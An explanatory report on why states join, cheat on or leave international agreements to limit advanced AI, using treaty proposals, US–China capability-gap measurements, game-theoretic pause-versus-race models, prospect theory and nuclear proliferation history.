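# How strategic disadvantage leads states to join or defect from international AI control agreements

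## What an AI control agreement is and what a disadvantaged state can do about one

An AI control agreement is an agreement between states to limit or monitor the development of advanced artificial intelligence, for example by capping the computing power a developer may use to train one model. Researchers have drafted such agreements since at least 2023, and in 2026 the United States and China began to discuss some of the mildest forms. The idea comes from arms control, in which states accept limits on themselves in exchange for limits on their rivals.

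A state that is behind in AI has reasons both to want limits and to refuse them. Limits can stop the leading state from extending its lead, perhaps to a point where nobody could catch up, but they can also make a temporary gap permanent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis of a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields), finds that either reaction is possible. Under some conditions, the frontrunner and the laggard both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, although each fears being the only one to pause. Under others, the frontrunner does better by pausing, but the laggard still expects more from racing to close the gap. In the model, the outcome depends on the size of the gap and the risk of catastrophe. These results are theoretical, since no government has yet had to decide whether to accept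 such a pause.

The leader is the state with the most capable AI at a given time. A trailing state is behind the leader but could plausibly overtake it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent referred to such a pair as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). A middle power has economic or diplomatic weight but little chance of leading in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are examples. All three joined a US-led declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A trailing state that accepts a cap may give up a chance at first place. Because a middle power has little chance of leading anyway, it has other concerns, such as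 its access to other countries' chips and models.

### The range of agreements

Proposals differ mostly in how much a state gives up and how much inspection it must accept. The least demanding include channels for warning a rival about serious AI incidents, such as the one that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. War on the Rocks classes these channels as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and points out that they do not change the balance of AI power.

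Transparency rules go further, and might require governments to exchange their methods for testing models, report large training runs or declare how many AI chips they hold. A nervous state may find even this too risky. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can threaten a country's security.

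Agreements with real limits usually start from a threshold of training compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals whose thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers of models above the threshold would have to meet requirements on safety testing, security and management. Some drafts add tiers, such as one by Tolga Bilge that would reserve models above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that relies on audits, in which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if its risks were unacceptable.

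The strictest proposals would stop frontier development, at least for a time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, and eventually to use it for a global halt that could last decades. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has also drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would phase in its limits. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario against which Gan tests his model, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres in the meantime.

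How binding an agreement is does not determine how much it limits. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the convention does not limit how capable a model may become.

As of late November 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI is in force. The most recent understanding between the United States and China, on human control of military AI, does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Council of Europe convention is not in force either. In October, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification,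 by the European Union.

For a weaker state, the design of a limit can matter more than its strictness. A uniform ceiling on capabilities stops the leader first, and states below the ceiling can keep advancing until they reach it, so the gap narrows. An immediate stop to all capability work preserves the gap. A joint laboratory moves the most advanced work out of national programs, which may suit a state that had little prospect of reaching that level alone.

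### Why proposals target chips

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, an empirical regularity that researchers call scaling laws, so a compute threshold can serve as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. Frontier training also requires hardware that other states can see and withhold. It takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher note, and these come from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Training data and model design are much harder to measure, and there is no objective standard for data quality. Members can also withhold chips to put pressure on outsiders, and MIRI's draft would use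 export controls against states that do not join. A compute threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so some proposals have the parties review the number every year, and two researchers in the review suggest doing so every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the compute used to improve and run a model after its initial training.

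### The choices open to a state

A government that has such an agreement in front of it can do roughly five things.

- It can stay out and build. What it expects to get this way is its outside option, and an agreement has to offer at least as much to win it over.
- It can join and comply, accepting limits on itself because they bind its rivals too.
- It can join and cheat, developing forbidden systems in secret while it remains a party. This is a covert violation.
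- It can withdraw, which means leaving openly, whether or not the treaty permits it.
- It can sabotage or attack a rival's programme, slowing the rival down instead of speeding itself up. This requires no agreement at all: one of the scenarios that Barnett and Scher describe is a world in which mutual threats of sabotage keep AI development slow.

Some governments take a position between these by signing a treaty without ratifying it, as the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have done with the Council of Europe convention. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain that signing is attractive because it earns a government credit for supporting the treaty without forcing it to change its domestic rules immediately. A signatory must still refrain from acts that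 would defeat the treaty's purpose. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, before its full obligations begin.

Writers on arms races often use "defection", a term from game theory, for every uncooperative choice. The term suits models with few moves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for example, compares racing with pausing, so refusing to sign, secretly violating an agreement and openly leaving it all count as racing. But these choices have different causes and remedies. A state that refuses to join has judged the terms worse than staying out, and better terms might change its mind. A state that cheats may like the agreement, because it benefits from its rival's restraint and expects to benefit more by advancing in secret, so closer monitoring would work where more generous terms may do little. A state that withdraws had earlier found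 the terms acceptable, so something has since changed, perhaps its rival's conduct or its own prospects.

A state may attack because it fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others, even if it has no objection to the terms of any treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states with such fears have started preventive wars in the past, but gives several reasons to doubt that a government would do so over a technology that is still theoretical.

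Outsiders can also mistake enforcement for defection. In Gan's model, countries enter an agreement voluntarily, pay for monitoring, and can advance in secret. If a government discovers a rival's secret advance early enough, it restarts its own development, because recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. The prospect of this restart helps deter cheating, but to a third country the restart would look much like a withdrawal.

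### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain is what it gains regardless of how others do, while its relative gain is what it gains compared with its rivals. A state can have one without the other, as in this invented example. Suppose the future benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 units, of which the leader can expect 70 and the trailing state 30. If the two race, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If both pause and work on safety, the chance falls to 10%.

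Racing is then worth 42 to the leader (0.6 × 70) and 18 to the trailing state (0.6 × 30). Pausing is worth 63 to the leader and 27 to the trailing state. Both gain in absolute terms from pausing, the leader by 21 and the trailing state by 9. The benefits still divide 70 to 30, but the gap between the two states grows from 24 units to 36.

Whether the trailing state accepts depends on how much it minds that difference. If it counts each extra unit of the leader's advantage as a loss of *k* units of its own, the pause is worth 9 − 12*k* to it, which is negative when *k* exceeds 0.75. A government that cares about its share of the total rather than the gap in units would not object to the difference. The payoffs in Gan's model resemble the second case, because a mutual pause makes each country better off by reducing the risk of catastrophe and the costs of development, while the shares of strategic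 control stay the same. The model assumes these payoffs, so they are not evidence of how governments weigh a rival's gains.

Even a trailing state that doesn't envy the leader can turn down the pause, because the race may change the shares. The table keeps the same catastrophe risks and 70–30 division under a pause, and varies only how the race affects the shares.

| Division of benefits if both race | Leader: race | Leader: pause | Trailing state: race | Trailing state: pause |
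|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 70–30 | 42 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
| Leader pulls away, 90–10 | 54 | 63 | 6 | 27 |
| Trailing state draws level, 50–50 | 30 | 63 | 30 | 27 |

A trailing state that expects the leader to pull away would get 6 from racing and 27 from pausing, so it has good reason to sign. If it expects to draw level, it would get 30 from racing and 27 from pausing, so it stays out, even if it doesn't care how much the leader gains. Today's gap is the same in both cases. Even when the trailing state is willing to sign, the leader has to agree too. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were only 20%, a leader that expected to pull away would get 72 from racing and 63 from pausing, and would refuse.

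### Present disadvantage and feared disadvantage

A state can act out of disadvantage before it has fallen behind, because so much depends on where its government thinks the race is going. Present disadvantage is an existing gap in time or measured performance. Feared disadvantage is a gap that a government expects, and the leading state can fear one as much as any other state. Both are hard to establish because AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues write, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is gaining.

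Gan's calibration suggests how long a leader's advantage might last if it paused alone. A rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the frontier, which runs out as the gap closes. A rival with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any real country, but they show why a leader with a comfortable lead today might still refuse to pause unless its rival did too.

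Fear of losing the lead can push a government either way on a joint agreement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. A leading state that expects to lose its lead anyway could favor an agreement instead. In the table, if it expects the trailing state to draw level, it gets 30 from the race and 63 from the pause. It then becomes more eager to sign than the trailing state, provided it trusts that the limits will also bind its rival.

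## How a state comes to see its position as unacceptable and builds AI to change it

To forecast the race, a government has to estimate how far behind it is, whether the gap is growing, what it would lose by finishing second, whether it could recover later, and whether it has the chips, people and money to catch up. It may be pessimistic about some of these and not others. A state that is far behind may therefore tolerate its position because it thinks second place is safe, while one that is slightly behind, or even ahead, may find its position intolerable.

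### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually express the gap between US and Chinese AI in months. They find the US model that performed about as well as the newest Chinese one and count the time between the two release dates.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, its Capabilities Index. It separately measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Alexander Barry, makes the same comparison for hacking skills alone.

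The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation borrows its method from school examinations. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to cybersecurity. The statistical model gives each AI system *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the system solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

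When a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which puts all the systems on one scale. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a second Chinese model with earlier US releases.

Britain's AI Security Institute made a narrower comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

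| Source | Comparison | Lag | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | US and Chinese models, from 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | The 2026 releases, since its data run to December 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Nationality, and any closed Chinese model |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | Unreleased models |
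| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | Later releases on both sides |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | Everything except cyber |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Everything except cyber |

The results agree closely enough to rule out both parity and a gap of several years, at least for released models, but they are less precise than they look. In Epoch's data for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3, but their margins of error overlap. The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro about two months behind, not eight. CAISI found it close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions (90% against 96%) but far behind on a private software test that no developer could have trained on (44% against 78%). CAISI chose its benchmarks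 before it saw the results, which guards against cherry-picking, but it is a US agency, so Beijing has reason to discount its figures.

A lag measured in months can also understate the gap in capability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported on a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never ran its own code on the target, which the best models did about 20 times. US models had improved sharply in the spring, and a rival a few months behind had not yet made the same gains.

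The gap looks very different in percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top US and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and it put the US lead at 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). In the autumn, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. They compared scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark collection. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28% below the best US model's 65, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. When most leading models can solve most of a benchmark, their scores bunch near the top, and a small percentage gap may hide a large difference on hard tasks.

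Model benchmarks don't measure how many chips a country has or how widely its firms and armed forces use AI. The lag figures also leave out price. AISI estimates that one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. A government that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy could conclude from these prices that it is doing well.

### Whether the gap is growing and whether a state can close it

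Whether China appears to be catching up with the US in AI or falling further behind depends on when a government checks. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Each Chinese release shortens the lag, which then grows until the next one.

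Over a longer period the evidence is mixed. The gap in AISI's cyber figures narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, and Mint reports that Bloomberg's percentage fell from 15% to 9% to 3% within the year. A trade journalist writing in Tom's Hardware expects a reversal, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind as the United States tightens its rules on chips and US companies make their models harder to copy. Part of the support for this projection is weak, because the article cites a six-to-seven-month gap from Epoch as a gap in general intelligence, but the Epoch analysis with that figure covers only cyber.

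To judge whether it can catch up, a trailing state has to consider what goes into future AI models as well as today's models. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the US share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's strengths are less useful than they seem. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the surplus for computation without advanced chips. Well-known researchers have returned from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

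A follower can keep up more cheaply by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this aggressively. Several of the leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. Copying helps a follower stay close more than it helps it overtake, because less is left to copy as the gap closes.

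A state with a comfortable lead may still feel insecure. Qian, of the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that when Americans see China behind on benchmarks, they switch to other measures, such as electricity, talent or commercial use, and find reasons for alarm in those. Her evidence comes from conversations and commentary, so it does not establish how common this habit is among officials. But if she is right, measuring the capability gap more accurately would do little to reassure a government that is looking for reasons to worry.

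### What losing would mean

How much falling behind matters depends on what the winner gains. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991. He reasons that once a country has AI that does AI research, its progress accelerates, and a lead of a few months becomes a technological lead of many years. Segal likewise writes that weaker powers may never catch up if models can rapidly improve themselves but still need colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital. He adds that superintelligence is not a given and that some AI researchers are sceptical.

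The main objection is that the loser may still have nuclear weapons. In a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's arsenal in a first strike. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) summarize his reasons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*: the attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or deliver warheads by other means. If Fearon is right, even a much richer and better-armed state could not safely invade a nuclear power.

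Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the argument to conventional war. A clever opponent avoids being predictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some of the time. He describes Germany's plan for defeating France in 1940 as brilliant but still a gamble, because the Allies could have cut off the attacking army had they understood the plan sooner. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has prompted jamming, netting and other defenses. And a military victory may not achieve what a government wanted, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

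These arguments draw on past wars between human commanders, and their weak point is the speed of innovation. Ukraine and Russia can counter each other's innovations because they innovate at roughly similar rates. If one side's research ran many times faster, the other's response might come too late. Weisiger considers cyberattack the most plausible route to a large advantage but doubts that an AI could reliably cross an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. The Stuxnet malware did cross one, reaching Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz on removable drives. Disabling some centrifuges is still far from disabling a nuclear arsenal, and a government would need to be almost certain of success before attempting that.

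So the disagreement is about whether nuclear forces could still survive a first strike, and whether the leader's advantage would compound faster than others could respond. Nobody can test either today. If nuclear forces could survive, the loser keeps its independence and has time to recover, though it may still lose markets, influence and the smaller disputes that nuclear threats do not settle. If they could not, and the leader's advantage did compound too fast for others to respond, a state that finishes second may never recover.

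In the meantime, governments will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Weisiger concedes much the same, since he expects military AI to be destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long period before advanced AI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals have, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety and security, and Kreps and colleagues leave the dispute open.

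Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that winning may bring less than advocates of racing expect. They think the best reason for racing, to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, is an equally good reason for international cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. This conclusion goes further than their argument supports, because it requires cooperation that actually restrains the adversary. A government that expects its rival to cheat could accept everything they say about the dangers of a race and still decide to build AGI.

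### Why a recent loss can encourage a gamble

So far, this section has assumed that the state calculates carefully. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, gives a reason to expect otherwise from a state that believes it is losing. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to make hypothetical choices about money. Offered a certain gain of 3,000 or an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, 80% of people chose the certain gain. When the same amounts were losses, 92% chose the 80% chance of losing 4,000 over the certain loss of 3,000. People judged outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final amounts of wealth, and took more risk to avoid a loss.

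Tversky and Kahneman measured this in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), using the choices of 25 graduate students. The median student valued a gain of *x* at x^0.88 and a loss of *x* at −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent means that each additional unit matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

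Suppose a state has fallen behind, and accepting its new position would leave it 40 units below its former parity. It could instead launch a crash program with a 48% chance of restoring parity and a 52% chance of failing and leaving it 80 units below parity. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the theory's further claim that people misjudge probabilities.

| | Reference point: old parity | Reference point: new position |
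|---|---|---|
| Accept the new position | −2.25 × 40^0.88 = −57.8 | 0 |
| Launch the crash program | 0.52 × (−2.25 × 80^0.88) = −55.3 | 0.48 × 40^0.88 − 0.52 × 2.25 × 40^0.88 = −17.7 |

The program has an expected loss of 41.6, so a state that maximized expected value would accept the certain loss of 40 instead. But a state that measures its losses from the old parity values the program slightly more (−55.3 against −57.8), because the second 40 units of loss hurt less than the first. It therefore accepts a larger expected loss for the chance of losing nothing.

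Once the state regards its new position as normal, it no longer counts accepting that position as a loss. The same program now offers a gain of 40 or a loss of 40, and the state rejects it. In this example, a state that still measures itself against parity will gamble if the chance of success is at least about 46%, while one that has adjusted needs about 69%. If governments behave like the students, a state is most likely to gamble soon after it falls behind. A leading state can react in the same way when its lead shrinks, if it feels entitled to the old lead.

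It is hard to know what a government regards as normal. Jack Levy, in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), explains that analysts cannot easily observe a leader's reference point, and that an ordinary weighing of advantages and disadvantages often predicts the same behavior. A trailing state might measure itself against its own past, its rival's present position or the position it planned to reach. If an analyst infers that a leader felt a loss only because the leader took a risk, the loss cannot explain the risk. Rose McDermott tried to avoid this circularity in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) by judging the leader's situation separately from the decision. She interprets Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980 as a gamble by a president who was already losing at home and abroad. But in a later review of the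 field, she noted that prospect theory does not explain well how people arrive at their reference points.

Students choosing between sums of money are also very different from a cabinet choosing a national AI program. A group may correct an individual's bias or reinforce it. Prospect theory is best used here as a warning about timing, and it cannot predict what China or the United States will do.

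### When a state builds and when it relies on a substitute

A state that finds its position unacceptable does not have to build its own frontier AI. It may already have a nuclear deterrent that protects it from the worst outcomes, or an ally that will share the technology and defend it. AI offers too few cases to show which governments choose which course, but nuclear weapons provide a longer record.

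Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), followed countries from 1945 to 2000 and distinguished between exploring the nuclear option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models, which estimate how a country's circumstances affect its risk of an event in a given year. States in long-running rivalries or frequent military disputes were more likely to move toward nuclear weapons. A security guarantee from a great power and integration into the world economy each made this less likely. Economic development increased the risk at first, because poor countries could not afford a program, but the effect weakened as countries became rich.

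In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke treated starting a program and possessing weapons as separate outcomes. Security concerns and technological capability helped explain which states started programs. Security also mattered for possession, along with economic capacity and domestic politics. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a program, although states that did not want nuclear weapons may also have been more willing to sign.

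*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) uses strategic theory and case studies, rather than statistical estimates, to argue that a state needs both a motive and an opportunity to build nuclear weapons. The motive is a serious threat that neither its conventional forces nor its allies can handle. A state has the opportunity if its rivals can't easily stop it by force, either because it is strong or because an ally protects it. The Soviet Union was strong enough to go ahead. Iraq had the motive but was weak and had no protector. West Germany and South Korea depended on the United States, which could both reassure and pressure them.

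The three studies agree that a threat pushes states to build nuclear weapons when they have no protection against it, and that a reliable ally holds them back. It is unclear how far this finding can be relied on, because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. Mark Bell also found, in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), that most of the variables in this literature did little to predict cases outside the data used to fit the models.

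Unlike nuclear weapons, AI earns money, so a country may build it without facing any threat. A small nuclear arsenal acquired late still deters a state with a much larger one, which is why a state could be content to be the fifth to get nuclear weapons. The dispute over decisive advantage is about whether a second-best AI offers similar security. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to how threats and allies affect a state's decision to build AI than to the value of having the second-best AI.

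A nuclear arsenal is a good substitute for AI if a state mainly fears invasion, but a poor one if it fears economic dependence, hacking or foreign influence over what its citizens read and believe. Russia's public statements fit this distinction. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and that he did not want anyone to hold a monopoly. He repeated the warning about a monopoly at a government meeting on AI in May 2019. At a conference in Moscow in November 2023, he complained more specifically that Western models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and said their dominance in Russia would be unacceptable and dangerous. Although Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, its companies Sber and Yandex still build language models.

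Speeches like these show how the Russian government justifies its AI policy, but not necessarily why it chose that policy. Putin was also promoting domestic technology to an audience that included its developers. Still, missiles cannot prevent the harm he described in 2023, and a domestic model can prevent it without being the best in the world, so a state with this motive can be satisfied with AI well behind the leader's.

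### Do export controls strengthen a rival's resolve?

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Critics often argue that such controls slow a rival but make it more determined to build its own technology. Each of these effects needs separate evidence.

The controls probably slow Chinese developers. Qian considers advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on China's progress. According to reports collected by Tom's Hardware, after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies, Z.ai delayed its releases and some of those data centers had spare computing capacity. Domestic replacements are well behind. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia says its Rubin chip can perform 50 quadrillion when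 running models.

Others think the effect is fading. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst whose 3% estimate Mint reports, believes Chinese companies are building alternatives and getting more out of the hardware they have. A cheap and efficient model is consistent with his view, but it does not show that the controls have failed, since the same engineers might have done better with more chips. Nobody can measure the full delay, because we can't observe how China would have done with free access to Nvidia's products.

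Evidence that the 2022 US chip export controls strengthened China's resolve is harder to find, because a government's determination can't be observed directly. One sign is that China's state-backed semiconductor fund raised about 344 billion yuan in 2024, up from 204 billion in 2019 and 139 billion in 2014. Another is that DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips. But China started the fund eight years before the controls and published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, so the controls cannot have created its ambition. They may have made it more urgent and given officials a better argument for spending on it.

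Chinese companies may want independence from American technology less than the state does. They kept renting Nvidia's chips abroad for as long as the rules allowed. If Z.ai really did delay its models when renting became harder, it still depended on foreign hardware four years after the first export controls. Controls that close the remaining loopholes bring companies closer to the state's position by leaving them little to buy except Chinese chips.

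Britain's nuclear program shows why cause and effect are hard to separate. In 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, a partner in the wartime bomb project. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own weapon and tested it in 1952. Losing American cooperation made an independent program look necessary to ministers who might otherwise have shared an American one. However, they had already approved a reactor to produce plutonium in December 1945, before the Act passed.

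The British case suggests that denying a state a technology is most likely to push it to build its own if it already wants the technology and can plausibly make it. China meets both conditions, at least in its government's view. If a country had no realistic prospect of making advanced chips, the same restrictions would be more likely to increase its dependence on any willing supplier. Controls could also have this effect on China if they convinced Beijing that it could not catch up, but a government that has just been cut off may be slow to accept that, and until it does, it has strong reason to build.

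## When a trailing state gains more by pausing than by racing

A trailing state offered a joint pause has to weigh its chance of overtaking the leader against the risk that a race ends in catastrophe for both. Researchers have built several formal models of this choice. Because the researchers choose the payoffs, the models can't predict what China or the United States will do, but they can show what a government would have to believe to prefer a pause.

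### A model of a leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six co-authors, addresses a moratorium most directly. It is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the mathematics, but the assumptions deserve close scrutiny.

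Each of two states chooses once whether to race or to pause. The result depends on five quantities.

- The capability gap, *D*, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and economic size, rolled into one number. Zero means parity.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, uses the value of a safe victory as its unit. If *C* is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good.
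- Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker state wins anyway.
- The safety level, *s*, is the winner's chance of avoiding a catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

The 15% risk from racing comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad. But they were judging the risk from advanced AI in general, not the risk of racing compared with pausing.

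If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed worth 1 − s, or 0.15, so a trailing state can shrink the gap from *D* to *D* − 0.15. A safe winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*. In a catastrophe both receive −*C*. The expected payoff of state *i* against its rival *j* is therefore

EUᵢ = Pr(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + Pr(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

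A pause here is not a permanent ban. Both states slow down until the technology is safe, and then one of them still wins.

Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Above the first, it pauses if its rival does, and above the second, it pauses even if its rival races. In the formulas below, B is (1 − s)/σ. The last two columns apply the formulas to a case with *s* = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and *D* = 0.2.

| Who pauses, and when | Smallest *C* at which it does so | *W* = 1 | *W* = 0.7 |
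|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if its rival pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | −0.38 | −0.57 |
| Leader, if its rival races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| Trailing state, if the leader pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | 3.56 | 2.19 |
| Trailing state, if the leader races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 | 16.4 | 11.2 |

The negative numbers mean that the leader would match a pause no matter how much or how little harm a catastrophe would do. It is already likely to win, so it has little to gain from cutting corners.

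The thresholds divide the possibilities into four worlds, according to which outcomes are stable. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both states to pause. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, so each state does what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the trailing state races. In Preemption, both race.

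### A trailing state that changes its mind

Suppose *C* is 3 in the case above. The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause. The trailing state can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. The expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Leader, *W* = 1 | Trailing state, *W* = 1 | Leader, *W* = 0.7 | Trailing state, *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
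| Only the trailing state races | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Only the leader races | 0.39 | −0.41 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Both race | 0.30 | −0.35 | 0.33 | −0.12 |

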